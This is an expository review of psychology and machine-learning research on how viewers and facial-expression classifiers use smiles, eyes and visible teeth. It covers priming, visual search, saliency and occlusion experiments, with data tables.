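A positive score means students responded faster after the other face than after the neutral one. At a delay of 550 milliseconds, students took 730 milliseconds to judge a smile-free pleasant scene after a neutral face, 688 after a happy face and 737 after an angry-eyed smile. The scores are therefore 42 for the happy face and −7 for the angry-eyed smile. The table gives the scores at all four delays.

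| Task and scene | Face shown first | 170 ms | 340 ms | 550 ms | 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it pleasant? (pleasant scene, no smile) | Happy | −6 | 15 | 42 | 50 |
| | Smile, neutral eyes | −2 | 7 | 17 | 21 |
| | Smile, sad eyes | −4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| | Smile, angry eyes | 3 | −1 | −7 | −11 |
| Is anyone smiling? (pleasant scene with a smile) | Happy | 45 | 49 | 46 | 52 |
| | Smile, neutral eyes | 44 | 46 | 48 | 45 |
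| | Smile, sad eyes | 40 | 42 | 37 | 33 |
| | Smile, angry eyes | 39 | 39 | 30 | 26 |

In the pleasantness task, only the happy face's scores at 550 and 800 milliseconds differed significantly from zero. In the smile task, every score was significant except the one for angry-eyed smiles at 800 milliseconds. So all the smiles made another smile easier to detect, but only a smile with happy eyes reliably made an unrelated pleasant scene easier to judge.

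When the pleasant scenes did contain smiles, the scores at 550 milliseconds for judging whether the scenes were pleasant were 63 milliseconds after happy faces, 46 after smiles with neutral eyes, 32 after smiles with sad eyes and 27 after smiles with angry eyes. Subtracting the scores for smile-free scenes leaves 21, 29, 31 and 34 milliseconds, which is roughly what a smile shared by face and scene contributes. This contribution is similar for all four faces, while the scores for smile-free scenes fall from 42 to −7 as the eyes become less happy. This is the best evidence in the study that viewers can register a smile separately from its affective content.

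The blends may still have had affective content. With only 20 students at each delay, a real effect of 17 or 21 milliseconds could easily fail to reach significance, and the neutral-eyed smile's scores are about 40% of the happy face's. The blends also fall in a sensible order, with neutral eyes above sad eyes and sad eyes above angry ones. Before unpleasant scenes, angry-eyed smiles sped up responses by 15 and 18 milliseconds at the two longest delays, while happy faces slowed them by 16 and 22. None of these differences was significant, but they are in the direction one would expect if the angry-eyed smile were mildly unpleasant. The results fit a gradual change in affective content at least as well as a sharp line between genuine smiles and all others.

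Smiling faces may have produced the perceptual priming partly by making viewers readier to answer "yes", as well as by making a second smile easier to see. If so, they should also slow "no" answers. They did slow "no" answers to smile-free pleasant scenes by 11 to 21 milliseconds at the three longer delays, though not significantly. At the 170-millisecond delay there was almost no slowing, yet the gain for scenes with smiles was already about 40 milliseconds. Readiness to answer "yes" may therefore explain part of the later effect, but probably not the early one.

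### Which comes first

Calvo and colleagues interpret the delays as evidence that viewers process a smiling face in two stages. In their account, viewers register the shape of the smile within 170 milliseconds and use it to categorise the face. They extract the face's affective content only after about 500 milliseconds, once they have combined the mouth with the eyes, so every smiling face tends to look happy until then.

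However, the delay does not directly measure when the brain extracts information from the face. At the shortest delay, students in the smile task still took about 680 milliseconds to respond after the scene appeared, and information from the face could have reached them at any time in that interval. Calvo and colleagues accept that such figures are better evidence of the order of the processes than of their absolute timing.

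Other priming studies have found earlier effects. According to Calvo and Nummenmaa, Lipp and colleagues (2009) found affective priming from happy, angry, fearful and sad faces at 300 milliseconds, and McLellan and colleagues (2010) found that genuine smiles sped up responses to positive words more than posed smiles did at 100 milliseconds. Those experiments used words as the second stimulus, whereas Calvo and colleagues used scenes. A word may be quicker to evaluate than a photograph with several people in it, so the 550-millisecond figure could depend as much on the second stimulus as on the face.

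The fourth experiment compared the three judgements directly, using the brief displays and three groups of students described earlier. Averaged over all display times, accuracy was 95.1% for whether the mouth was smiling, 93.6% for whether the face was happy and 87.3% for whether the expression was pleasant. Correct answers took 597, 584 and 671 milliseconds, respectively. The pleasantness group was less accurate with displays of 20 and 40 milliseconds, but at 100 milliseconds the three groups no longer differed significantly in accuracy or speed.

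Viewers thus found it about as easy to call a face happy as to detect a smile, as one would expect if they used the smile for both. But the smile perfectly predicted all three answers in this experiment, whereas the blended faces in the first experiment made it unreliable. People, like classifiers, can appear to depend on a single feature because using it gives correct answers on the test. Viewers may have judged pleasantness more slowly because they detected the smile first and then needed an extra step to translate it into "pleasant", so the delay need not mean that they register affect late.

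### What a smile does to the eyes above it

The account so far treats the eyes and mouth as separate evidence that a viewer may or may not combine. Calvo, Fernández Martín and Nummenmaa (2013), in *A smile biases the recognition of eye expressions*, tested whether a smile changes how people judge the eyes. They directed viewers' attention to the eyes and masked the mouth from direct gaze, so that viewers could see it only in peripheral vision. Viewers judged whether the eyes, not the face, were happy.

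The smile biased these judgements even though viewers could not look directly at it. Parovel and Guidi report that smiling mouths led viewers to see non-happy eyes as happy, and that angry and sad mouths had a weaker influence. In a companion study, Calvo and Fernández-Martín found the same asymmetry and that the smile was the most salient of the three mouths. They conclude that its saliency strengthens the effect. The comparison can't isolate saliency, because a smile is also more diagnostic of happiness than an angry or sad mouth is of anger or sadness.

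These results make the first experiment harder to interpret. Calvo and colleagues had attributed "happy" answers to viewers who judged by the mouth and neglected the eyes. But if a smile makes angry eyes look less angry, some of those viewers may have answered "happy" because they considered the eyes and misjudged them. Their impression of the whole face might also have influenced an answer that was supposed to be about the eyes alone.

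Parovel and Guidi tried to get closer to what people see by asking about a visual property, how luminous the eyes looked. In their first experiment, 40 adults rated this on a scale from 1 to 5 in photographs of 20 people. The eyes always came from the person's neutral photograph, while the mouth was neutral, slightly smiling or fully smiling. Ratings rose with each step from neutral to a full smile, although the eyes were identical. How strongly the mouth appeared to smile accounted for 32.3% of the variance in the ratings, and how luminous the eyes looked on their own accounted for 3.4%.

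Parovel and Guidi found no significant change in the luminance, contrast or saliency of the eye region when the mouth changed, so a physical difference in the eyes is unlikely to have caused the brightening in their photographs. Calvo and colleagues, by contrast, found that non-happy eyes had an average saliency of 2.52 in the original faces and 0.59 above a smile. The two sets of saliency scores are not directly comparable, because the teams used different photographs and Parovel and Guidi converted theirs to greyscale before computing saliency.

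Their second experiment, with 40 other adults, included the combination that had been missing in 2012, smiling eyes above a neutral mouth. These are the average ratings of how luminous the eyes looked:

| Eyes | Mouth covered | Neutral mouth | Smiling mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.27 | 2.21 | 3.28 |
| Smiling | 3.24 | 2.30 | 3.57 |

With the mouth covered, smiling eyes looked almost one point brighter than neutral eyes. With a neutral mouth visible, the difference fell to 0.09 points. Applying the formulas for a two-by-two table to the four whole faces gives an effect of 1.17 points for the smiling mouth and 0.19 for the smiling eyes. If judgements of happiness followed the same pattern, a face with happy eyes and a neutral mouth would rarely look happy, and the mouth would clearly matter more than the eyes.

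That is far from certain, because participants may have called the eyes luminous because the person seemed happy. Parovel and Guidi argue against this because eyes that looked brighter in isolation still received higher ratings in a smiling face. But viewers could have based their ratings on how bright the eyes looked and then raised them for the smile. The authors acknowledge that they cannot rule out expectations or response biases, and they propose brief displays, inverted faces and direct brightness matching as further tests.

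### Does affect help people to say "happy"?

In their 2016 review, Calvo and Nummenmaa place a coarse sense of whether a face is pleasant or unpleasant before categorisation, whereas the 2012 paper placed affect after it. Both papers give affect little role in identifying the expression.

Part of the argument is that differences in affective content do not match differences in recognition. Happy faces are both the most pleasant and the easiest to recognise, but fearful faces are the hardest to recognise without being the most or least unpleasant, and surprised faces usually come second in accuracy although their affect is ambiguous. Happy faces keep their advantage even when people have to distinguish them from only one negative expression, which suggests that the advantage does not arise simply because the other five basic expressions include no pleasant one to compete with them.

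Some electrical brain responses differ between emotional and neutral faces within 150 to 350 milliseconds, but these differences tend to appear earlier for negative faces than for happy ones, whereas people name happy faces fastest. Calvo and Beltrán (2013) recorded these responses while people categorised expressions. Larger early responses were mostly associated with slower recognition or unrelated to its speed, and only one was associated with faster recognition. Later responses, which the review links to meaning and the choice of an answer, were more closely related to both accuracy and speed. Calvo and Nummenmaa accept that pleasantness may help somewhat in recognising happy faces, but they find no such role for arousal.

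In *What makes a smiling face look happy?*, Calvo, Gutiérrez-García and Del Líbano (2016; in print 2018) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used regression to predict how often viewers called genuine and blended smiling faces happy. The predictors were the saliency of the eyes and mouth, the distinctiveness of the eye expression, ratings of valence and arousal, and individual action units. For both kinds of face, the main predictor was how pleasant the whole expression looked.

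The saliency of the eyes did contribute to the results for the blends. The later the eyes became salient relative to the smile, the more likely viewers were to call the face happy. Blends also looked happier when the eye expression was less distinctive, when the cheeks were raised, and when the brow was less lowered, the upper eyelids less raised or the nose less wrinkled. This supports one part of the 2012 account, that a conspicuous smile can make viewers notice the frown later.

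Del Líbano and colleagues then found a similar result for valence using finer gradations. They blended the non-happy eyes with happy ones in steps of 10%, from fully happy to fully non-happy, and kept the smile the same. One group of 100 students judged whether each face was happy, and another 100 rated its valence. Across 1,584 images, the two measures correlated at 0.91. In a regression that also included action units, valence accounted for 49.6% of the variance in "happy" answers that no other predictor could explain, while raising the inner brow accounted for 3.5% and wrinkling the nose for 1.4%.

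The judgements also changed at similar points. Viewers called smiling faces happy less often, and rated them less pleasant, once the eyes were 20% angry. With neutral eyes, pleasantness ratings fell at 40% and the share of "happy" answers fell at 50%. "Not happy" answers outnumbered "happy" ones from 60% onwards for angry eyes, but only at 100% for neutral eyes.

What varied in each set of faces explains much of the conflict with the review. The review is about why people recognise some of the six basic expressions better than others, while the regressions concern which of many smiling faces look happy. Every face in the regressions had an open smile, so the saliency and diagnostic value of the mouth hardly varied and could not predict differences between faces, however much people rely on the mouth. If the researchers had included faces without smiles, the mouth would almost certainly have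 been a strong predictor, since adding a smile raised "happy" answers by at least 32 points in 2012. The regressions therefore show that valence tracks the influence of the eyes when a smile is already present, but not that valence matters more than the smile.

A valence rating is also not a pure measure of affect. Viewers rated each face without time pressure, after seeing all of it. Someone who has already decided that a face looks happy will naturally rate it as pleasant, so a high correlation could arise even if affect played no part in the decision. Using separate groups prevented one answer from directly influencing the other, but both groups may have formed the same impression in the same way. Priming is less open to this objection because nobody asks the viewer to evaluate the face.

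The priming scores are compatible with the ratings if affective content changes gradually. On the nine-point scale, fully neutral eyes lowered the rating of a smiling face by 2.66 points, sad eyes by 2.76 and angry eyes by 5.09. The affective priming scores also fell from neutral to sad to angry eyes, but the gap between neutral and sad eyes was much smaller in the ratings. A reasonable explanation is that the smile makes "happy" a strong candidate early on, while the eyes determine both how pleasant the face looks and whether the viewer keeps that answer. It remains unclear whether the pleasantness itself influences the decision, because these studies measured the affective content of the blends but did not vary it independently of the eyes.

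The angry-eyed smile is the best case for settling this. It was rated 5.09 points below happy faces on a scale that ends at 9, so its average rating was at most 3.91, which is on the unpleasant side of the midpoint. Yet viewers in 2012 called such faces happy a third of the time. They may have found those particular faces pleasant, so that "happy" matched how the faces appeared to them. Or they may have called a face happy while finding it unpleasant, a human version of the shortcut that researchers suspect in classifiers. Averages from different groups of students cannot distinguish these possibilities, but an experiment in which the same viewers categorise and rate each face could.

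## Human experiments on search, detection and visible teeth

The blended-face experiments measured how people label an expression once they are looking at the face. Saliency algorithms predict an earlier step, where attention goes first, and psychologists test this prediction with visual search. A viewer sees several faces at once and presses a key to report whether one has a different expression from the rest. If people find a happy face among neutral ones faster than they find an angry face, happy faces must either attract attention sooner or be easier to judge once found. Researchers disagree about whether the expression's emotional meaning or its appearance causes the difference.

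### Search times for six expressions

Calvo and Nummenmaa (2008), in *Detection of Emotional Faces*, compared all six basic expressions in this task. In each display, six photographs surrounded a seventh of the same person. Either all seven faces were neutral, or one of the outer six showed an emotion. One group of 24 students provided the search times and accuracy in the table, and another 24 did the task while a camera tracked their eyes. The table's last column gives the share of photographs with visible teeth.

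| Expression | Search time (ms) | Correct | First look landed on the emotional face | Saliency at 311 ms | Photographs with teeth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 741 | 98% | 63% | 4.22 | 96% |
| Surprised | 816 | 98% | 54% | 0.51 | 21% |
| Disgusted | 827 | 96% | 54% | 1.21 | 68% |
| Fearful | 886 | 93% | 41% | 0.24 | 61% |
| Angry | 959 | 89% | 34% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Sad | 1,082 | 87% | 30% | 0.23 | 0% |

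If the students' eyes had moved to one of the outer faces at random, they would have landed on the emotional one about 17% of the time. On average, students took 348 milliseconds to look at a happy face and another 446 to press the key. For sad faces, each stage took about 538 milliseconds. Students therefore took 190 milliseconds longer to look at a sad face and about 90 milliseconds longer to press the key afterwards, so expression mainly affected how soon they found the face. A companion study, *Visual Search of Emotional Faces* (Calvo, Nummenmaa and Avero, 2008), also found that people looked at happy, surprised and disgusted faces earlier than at fearful, angry and sad ones.

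Calvo and Nummenmaa ran a saliency algorithm on each whole display to predict where attention should go. The algorithm selects the most salient point, suppresses it and moves to the next, and each step corresponds to a time after the display appears. At the fourth step, 311 milliseconds in, happy faces were more salient than all the others except disgusted ones. The researchers stress that this is close to the 348 milliseconds students took to look at a happy face.

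That match is weaker support than it seems, because the expressions did not differ reliably at any of the other four steps. If smiles dominated a crowd of neutral faces, they should have stood out at the first step. Saliency also explains little of the order of the other expressions. Angry and sad faces had almost the same saliency score, yet students found the angry ones 123 milliseconds faster.

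### Why Calvo and Nummenmaa credited features

On one influential view, people find certain expressions quickly because they register what the expressions mean. Öhman and Mineka proposed in 2001 that a fear module in the brain prioritizes signs of danger, such as an angry face. One could similarly argue that people find happy faces quickly because it is useful to spot a potential ally.

Calvo and Nummenmaa tested the role of meaning by turning the displays upside down. Happy faces were still the fastest to find, and their search times did not rise significantly (from 792 to 842 milliseconds). Search times rose by 191 milliseconds for angry faces and 258 for sad faces. They conclude that people find happy faces mainly by a single feature and rely more on the arrangement of the whole face to find angry and sad ones.

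They then showed other groups only part of each face. The table gives search times in milliseconds for three of the six expressions. Each row comes from a different group of 24 students.

| Visible part | Happy | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 741 | 959 | 1,082 |
| Mouth region only | 764 | 982 | 1,299 |
| Everything except the eyes | 711 | 990 | 1,083 |
| Everything except the mouth | 1,168 | 1,111 | 1,147 |
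| Eye region only | 1,448 | 1,168 | 1,378 |

The advantage of happy faces in this task came from the mouth. It persisted when only the mouth was visible, and removing the eyes did not reduce it. When only the eyes were visible, students found angry faces 280 milliseconds faster than happy ones.

The researchers prefer a feature-based explanation partly because it is simpler. The saliency program computes its map without information about meaning, so if the map is enough to predict search, meaning is not needed to explain it. They also cite Batty, Cave and Pauli (2005), who paired geometric shapes with threatening pictures and found that people did not later search for those shapes more efficiently. But they acknowledge that a link learned in the laboratory may differ from one learned over years of seeing faces. Calvo and Nummenmaa (2016) add that vision at first supplies only physical features,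 while the brain codes much of a face's affective value outside the sensory areas.

These experiments show that the mouth is enough to make happy faces easy to find, but not that its meaning is irrelevant. People can still recognise a smile upside down or without the rest of the face, and in the blended-face study they still called most inverted happy faces happy. Inversion and cropping are therefore good tests of whether viewers need the whole face, but not of whether they register what a smile means. These methods also cannot separate a smile's saliency from its diagnostic value, because a smile keeps both when the face is inverted or cropped.

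### Teeth, and measures that disagree

White teeth are the obvious candidate for the feature that people notice. Calvo and Nummenmaa first repeated the search task on a white background instead of a black one, expecting the teeth to stand out less. The order of the expressions did not change. This test was weak because, as they point out, the saliency of teeth depends more on the surrounding face than on the background.

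Happy faces were the most conspicuous expression on one measure and among the least conspicuous on another. In a saliency map of each single face, the mouth's relative score was 53% for happy faces, 33% for disgusted, 26% for surprised and 19% for angry. In contrast, measured separately, surprised mouths differed most from neutral ones, by 0.079 compared with 0.025 for happy mouths. In the global energy of the whole picture, happy and surprised faces were the most similar to neutral faces.

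Calvo and Nummenmaa suggest that the visual system may combine several properties in a way that no single measure captures, and that whole-face averages can miss local differences. Both suggestions are reasonable, but researchers should choose a measure before they see the search times. Otherwise, they could find support for saliency or evidence against it in the same photographs.

To isolate the effect of teeth, they divided the photographs of each expression by whether teeth were visible and compared how long students took to look at the emotional face:

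| Expression | Teeth visible (ms) | No teeth visible (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 351 | 493 |
| Disgusted | 353 | 454 |
| Angry | 389 | 558 |
| Fearful | 414 | 478 |
| Surprised | 391 | 365 |

The happy and angry rows provide the four cells of the two-by-two table of saliency and valence. By the formulas, visible teeth shortened the search by 156 milliseconds, three times as much as the 52 milliseconds for a pleasant expression. But only one of the 28 happy faces had no visible teeth, so the 493-millisecond time for happy faces without teeth comes from a single photograph. The angry row is more dependable because nine of the 28 angry faces showed teeth.

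Visible teeth made no significant difference to how soon students looked at fearful or surprised faces, and in the first experiment students took longer to find surprised faces that showed teeth. One possible reason is that visible teeth covered about half as many pixels in surprised faces as in happy ones. Another is that teeth stand out more between upturned or stretched lips than in a round, open mouth. Calvo and Nummenmaa think both are probably true.

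Teeth also affect the brain when nobody is searching for an expression, as Brunet and Ackerman found with the N170. DaSilva, Crager and colleagues (2016) report in *Something to sink your teeth into* that teeth increase the brain's electrical responses to mouth expressions. A larger response is evidence that the brain registers the teeth, but it does not show whether they change what the viewer thinks the face conveys.

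Saliency and meaning may be compatible explanations. *Remembering Who Was Where* describes the hypothesis that evolution shaped facial signals to suit the human visual system, so that the most important signals became the most conspicuous. If so, a viewer may find a smile because of its physical features, but the smile has those features because it is a useful signal. The hypothesis does not address what the viewer's brain processes during the search.

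### Why some studies find angry faces faster

In 1988, Hansen and Hansen found that people detect an angry face among happy ones faster than a happy face among angry ones. They also found that people detect angry faces faster than happy ones among neutral faces, the opposite of the result above. *Perceptual, Not Attentional, Guidance Drives Happy Superiority in Complex Visual Search* notes that researchers have replicated both the angry and happy advantages many times, so an explanation need not treat them as mutually exclusive. In *“Finding an Emotional Face” Revisited*, children and adults found happy faces faster than angry and fearful ones, whether or not the faces were from their own age group.

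Studies that use simple line drawings of faces typically find that people detect angry faces more easily than happy ones. When Calvo and Nummenmaa computed saliency for a widely used set of drawings, the happy faces had zero saliency among neutral ones, while the angry faces stood out. They attribute this to the angry brows and mouth, which run against the curve of the face's outline, whereas a happy mouth follows it. The advantage for angry faces in these drawings could therefore also have a physical cause.

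The researchers attribute the angry advantage in studies with photographs to small samples. People smile in much the same way but express anger in several ways, such as baring the teeth, pressing the lips together or frowning. A study with photographs of two or three people may therefore happen to include unusually striking angry faces. Of the 28 people pictured in the researchers' own experiments, five produced an angry advantage, and for those five the angry face was on average more salient than the happy one. This pattern is suggestive but not an independent test, because the researchers selected the five by search times.

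In *Of toothy grins and angry snarls*, Horstmann, Lipp and Becker (2012) ran a better test by varying the visibility of teeth independently of the expression. They attribute much of the advantage of emotional faces in photographs to visible teeth. The advantage can go to either happy or angry faces, depending on which show teeth. Newswise's press release about the experiments, *A toothy grin or angry snarl makes it easy to stand out*, reports that people searched twice as fast when the emotional face had an open mouth and visible teeth. In the photographs that Calvo and Nummenmaa used, 96% of happy faces but only 32% of angry ones showed teeth, so one would expect happy faces to have the advantage.

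Horstmann and colleagues also found that teeth mainly affected how fast people scanned the neutral faces. This is probably because viewers looking for teeth can quickly dismiss each closed mouth, while viewers looking for a closed-lip smile have to inspect every face more carefully. A different explanation is that a salient mouth attracts attention. The time before viewers first look at the emotional face doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it includes time spent on other faces. Still, 63% of first looks in the 2008 experiment went to the happy face, so attraction probably plays some part.

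The choice of photographs matters for similar reasons. Savage, Lipp and colleagues (*In search of the emotional face*, 2013) took the conflicting results as a sign that low-level features, rather than emotion, determine which face people find first. They used both NimStim and an older set by Ekman and Friesen. However, the name of a set does not predict the outcome. Among the studies that Calvo and Nummenmaa review, Hansen and Hansen found an angry advantage with the Ekman and Friesen photographs, Byrne and Eysenck found a happy advantage in people with low anxiety, and Purcell and colleagues found neither after removing visual flaws from Hansen and Hansen's pictures.

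Results also conflict when mouths are shown alone. Wirth and Wentura point out that Horstmann and Bauland found an angry advantage, whereas Calvo and Nummenmaa found a happy one. Wirth and Wentura argue that isolated mouths convey hardly any emotion, so only physical differences between the photographs can explain both findings. The conflict does suggest that the photographs matter, but the premise is doubtful for smiles, since people recognise happiness just as well from the mouth region as from the whole face.

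Teeth may not explain the entire advantage for happy faces. According to Newswise, people in the experiments by Horstmann and colleagues still found happy faces slightly faster than angry ones. The remaining advantage could come from the shape of a smile or from its meaning, and varying the teeth does not show which.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A viewer's readiness to say "yes" has a measure of its own, response bias, which Elsherif and colleagues calculated alongside d′:

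c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of 0 means the viewer favours neither answer. A negative c means they say "yes" readily, and a positive c means they are cautious about saying it. A viewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a c of 0, while one with 93% hits and 31% false alarms has a c of about −0.5, although both have a d′ of about 2.

People looked for eyes or a mouth in faces that were cut into strips and shown briefly between two masks. In the images without eyes, a mosaic with the same overall brightness and contrast replaced the eyes. Sensitivity (d′) was higher for fearful eyes than for neutral or happy ones, and higher for smiles than for fearful mouths. Changing the order of the strips had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but it did affect response bias (c). People were more willing to report eyes when the strips were in their normal order, and also when the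 expression was fearful.

Elsherif and colleagues conclude that expressive features stand out because of their low-level visual properties, while emotion and arrangement influence the decision. They found that the strength of a feature's coarse pattern of light and dark predicted its d′, a measure of how well people could tell it from a mosaic. This correlation is consistent with saliency, but a higher d′ doesn't prove that only the image's physical properties matter. Fearful eyes also have a distinctive shape, and familiarity with that shape could help people detect them.

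People in these experiments also detected eyes better than mouths, whereas the eyes contributed little in Calvo and Nummenmaa's search task. The detection task required people to distinguish eyes from a mosaic, while the search task required them to notice that one small pair of eyes in a crowd had a different expression. Measures of conspicuousness also differ here, as fearful eyes did not stand out more than angry or sad ones on the saliency maps. The mouth is therefore the most salient part of a face only for particular expressions, tasks and measures.

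### Changing contrast and colour

In the contrast task by Tholl and colleagues, the effect of contrast on response times depended on the expression (p < 0.001), but its effect on accuracy did not vary significantly between expressions (p = 0.074). Averaged over expressions, people were slightly more accurate when the contrast was lower than in the original photographs. They mistook neutral faces for negative ones more often when the contrast was raised.

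Higher contrast did not shift answers toward "positive", as it should have if conspicuousness alone made a face look happy. However, changing the contrast of the whole picture is a poor way to test the effect of a conspicuous mouth.

The saturation and contrast tasks are hard to compare. Tholl and colleagues tested contrast with grey photographs in which the emotional expressions were only 40% of full strength, and average accuracy was 65%. They tested saturation with the original colour photographs, and accuracy was 90%. Weak colours slowed the recognition of happy faces, while contrast had no significant effect on it, but this difference could be due to the strength of the expressions rather than colour.

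### Evidence that saliency is not enough

If saliency alone guided gaze, a toothy smile should attract it at any age. In *Dynamic Advances in Emotion Processing*, Segal and Moulson (2020) showed 63 seven-month-old infants videos of women's expressions. The infants looked most at the eyes of angry and neutral faces and most at the mouths of happy ones. The fearful faces also showed teeth, but Segal and Moulson single out only the happy faces for attention to the mouth.

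Earlier studies that Segal and Moulson review fit a simple saliency account less well. Soussignan and colleagues found that seven- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the mouths of happy animated faces than at other mouths, while three-month-olds looked at all expressions similarly. The images were equally salient for every age group, though poorer eyesight in the youngest infants may explain part of the difference. Peltola and colleagues found that, with still pictures, seven-month-olds spent 53% of their time on the eyes and 4% on the mouth, whether the face was happy, fearful or neutral.

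An open mouth also does not guarantee that an expression is easy to judge away from the centre of vision. Akselevich and Gilaie-Dotan (2024), in *Positive and negative facial valence perception are modulated differently by eccentricity*, asked people to judge the valence of faces shown for 200 milliseconds at the centre of vision or up to 4 degrees away. Happy and fearful faces both had open mouths. With Karolinska photographs, accuracy at 4 degrees fell from 93% to 74% for happy faces and from 85% to 47% for fearful ones. With NimStim photographs, it fell from 97% to 86% for happy faces, from 88% to 73% for fearful ones and from 90% to 66% for neutral ones. Accuracy fell least for happy faces in both sets, but the size of their advantage again depended on the photographs.

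The happy advantage also persists when people can look at each face for as long as they like. In Svärd, Wiens and Fischer (2012), *Superior Recognition Performance for Happy Masked and Unmasked Faces*, 19 younger and 20 older adults chose one of seven labels for each face. Younger adults had a d′ of 3.31 for happy faces, 2.45 for fearful ones and 2.43 for neutral ones. Older adults scored 3.01, 1.96 and 2.12, respectively. The researchers' correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 3.7 with this number of faces, so the scores for happy faces are close to the maximum and may understate the advantage.

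Saliency can explain why viewers notice a smile early, but that should matter little when they have time to examine the whole face. A simpler explanation for the advantage of happy faces is that a smile is diagnostic, because few other expressions could be labelled "happy". "Happy" was also the only clearly pleasant option among the seven. This cannot fully explain the advantage, since Svärd and colleagues also found it when faces were shown for more than 50 milliseconds and people chose only between happy, neutral and fearful.

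### From finding a face to labelling it

Search times and eye movements are good evidence about attention, such as which face people look at first and whether visible teeth shorten the search. But in Calvo and Nummenmaa's search task, students only had to report that one face differed from the others, so they could answer correctly by noticing a patch of teeth without identifying the expression. Similarly, people in the detection experiments only had to report that eyes or a mouth were present.

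Another of the 2008 experiments shows that one expression can be faster to find than another but slower to label. Calvo and Nummenmaa presented one face at a time, followed by a word, and asked whether the word described the expression. Happy faces were again fastest, at 701 milliseconds. Angry faces, which were among the slowest to find in a crowd, took 800 milliseconds, about the same as surprised and disgusted ones. Fearful faces, which students had found faster than angry ones, were slowest to match with a word, at 923 milliseconds. Saliency was related to where students looked first, but not to where they looked while deciding about the word.

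A snarl is the clearest example of a face that visible teeth make easy to find without making it pleasant. In Calvo, Fernández-Martín and Nummenmaa (2012), viewers rejected the label "happy" for two-thirds of the smiles with angry eyes, although the paper cites research that treats a smiling mouth as necessary and sufficient for that label. To find out whether visible teeth change the label a person or a model gives, researchers have to vary the teeth and record the label.

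## Which parts of the face classifiers use: covered regions, cropped faces and heat maps

Visible teeth can change a classifier's label only if the label depends on the mouth. Researchers can find out which parts of a face a classifier uses in three ways. They can cover a part and record how the output changes, which shows whether the classifier needs that part. They can train a new classifier on one part alone, which shows how much information that part holds. They can also compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each part contributed to a particular output.

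### Covering part of the face

The most direct test is to cover a region R of a photograph x and compare the classifier's score s for a label such as "happy" before and after:

importance of R = s(x) − s(x with R covered)

A region's importance can be measured by how much the classifier's score drops when that region is covered. If the score is 0.95 for the whole face, 0.30 with the mouth covered and 0.90 with the eyes covered, the importance of the mouth is 0.65 and that of the eyes is 0.05. Sliding a small cover across the picture and recording the drop at each position produces a heat map.

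In *Deep-Emotion*, Minaee and Abdolrashidi (2019) used a cruder version of this test on a network with fewer than ten layers. The network includes an attention module that learns to transform the image so that later layers receive its most useful part. They trained a separate copy on each of four image sets. Test accuracy was 70% on FER2013, a large set of small web photographs, and 92.8% on JAFFE, posed photographs of ten Japanese women. They then covered one square of the image at a time by setting its pixels to zero, and counted a region as important if covering it produced a wrong label.

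Minaee and Abdolrashidi's classifier mislabeled a happy face from JAFFE when the area around the mouth was covered, and an angry face when the eyes and eyebrows were covered. The area around the mouth was also the most important for fear. It stood out in all three fearful faces they compared, although the forehead mattered too in one.

These maps come from a handful of sample images, not from averages over a test set. Under the all-or-nothing rule, whether a region counts as important also depends on how confident the network was. A cover that lowers the winning score by 0.3 may change the label of a face that scored 0.5 but not of one that scored 0.95. For the neutral sample, nearly the whole face counted as important. The researchers attribute this to the need to check every part before ruling out an expression, but the network may instead have been unsure about that photograph, so that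 any cover changed the label.

People can also fail when the mouth is missing. In *The Influence of Key Facial Features on Recognition of Emotion*, people recognised happy cartoon faces only 28% of the time without the mouth, compared with over 95% in the other conditions. Guessing among the experiment's three expressions would give about the same result as 28%. Removing features made no significant difference for sad cartoon faces. A classifier that fails on a happy face without a mouth is therefore not necessarily judging it differently from people. But the comparison is loose, because a cartoon smile may be little more than a curved line, while a photograph without the mouth still shows raised cheeks.

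A covering test can miss a region that the classifier uses. Suppose a network outputs "happy" whenever it detects either a smile or raised cheeks. Covering only the mouth or only the cheeks doesn't change the output, because the other region is still visible. The test therefore gives both regions an importance of zero, although the network uses both.

The test can also exaggerate a region's importance, because a face with a black square on it is unlike anything in the training images, and that unfamiliarity may cause some of the loss. A black patch over the mouth is also conspicuous, and a network might treat it as a wide-open mouth. *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* uses a grey patch, which contrasts less with most skin but is still unfamiliar. Researchers can check for these effects by using several kinds of cover and by covering equally large areas elsewhere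 on the face. If only covers over the mouth change the label, whatever their colour, the strangeness of the image is an unlikely explanation.

### Training on one part alone

In *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in the Wild*, Lian, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network for each face region and tested it only on the same type of crop, so that no network had to classify an unfamiliar kind of image. A program located 68 landmarks on each face and used them to cut out the mouth, nose, eyes and combinations of these. The researchers did this with three sets of web photographs: FER+, for which ten people relabelled each image of an earlier set, RAF-DB, in which about 40 people labelled each image, and ExpW. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly. The last row, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, is the score for giving every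 image the most common label.

| Part of the face | FER+ | ExpW | RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 81.93 | 71.90 | 82.69 |
| Mouth and eyes | 81.57 | 67.27 | 67.83 |
| Mouth and nose | 77.01 | 66.96 | 63.14 |
| Eyes and nose | 77.29 | 61.46 | 58.87 |
| Mouth | 73.17 | 64.53 | 60.07 |
| Eyes | 55.21 | 56.48 | 50.20 |
| Nose | 68.81 | 53.51 | 49.02 |
| Most common label every time | 35.8 | 39.6 | 38.6 |

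The mouth was the most informative single region in all three datasets. The mouth-only networks reached about 90% of the whole-face accuracy on FER+ and ExpW, and 73% on RAF-DB. Adding the eyes to the mouth raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on FER+ and RAF-DB but by less than 3 on ExpW.

However, a mouth-only network can use nothing else, so its score shows that the mouth contains enough information for many correct answers, but not that a network trained on whole faces relies on it. The whole-face networks were the most accurate in every set, and on RAF-DB they beat the mouth-and-eyes networks by almost 15 points, so they must have used other parts of the picture there.

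The comparison between regions also favours the mouth, because the landmarks that Lian and colleagues list for the eye region cover one eyebrow and one eye, whereas the mouth region includes the whole mouth. Trimming the wide, flat crops of eyes and mouths to squares removes information. When the researchers padded the crops into squares instead, accuracy on RAF-DB rose from 40.16% to 50.20% for eyes and from 55.12% to 60.07% for mouths, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10. They trained each network five times and kept the run that did best on the test images, so all the scores are probably a little high.

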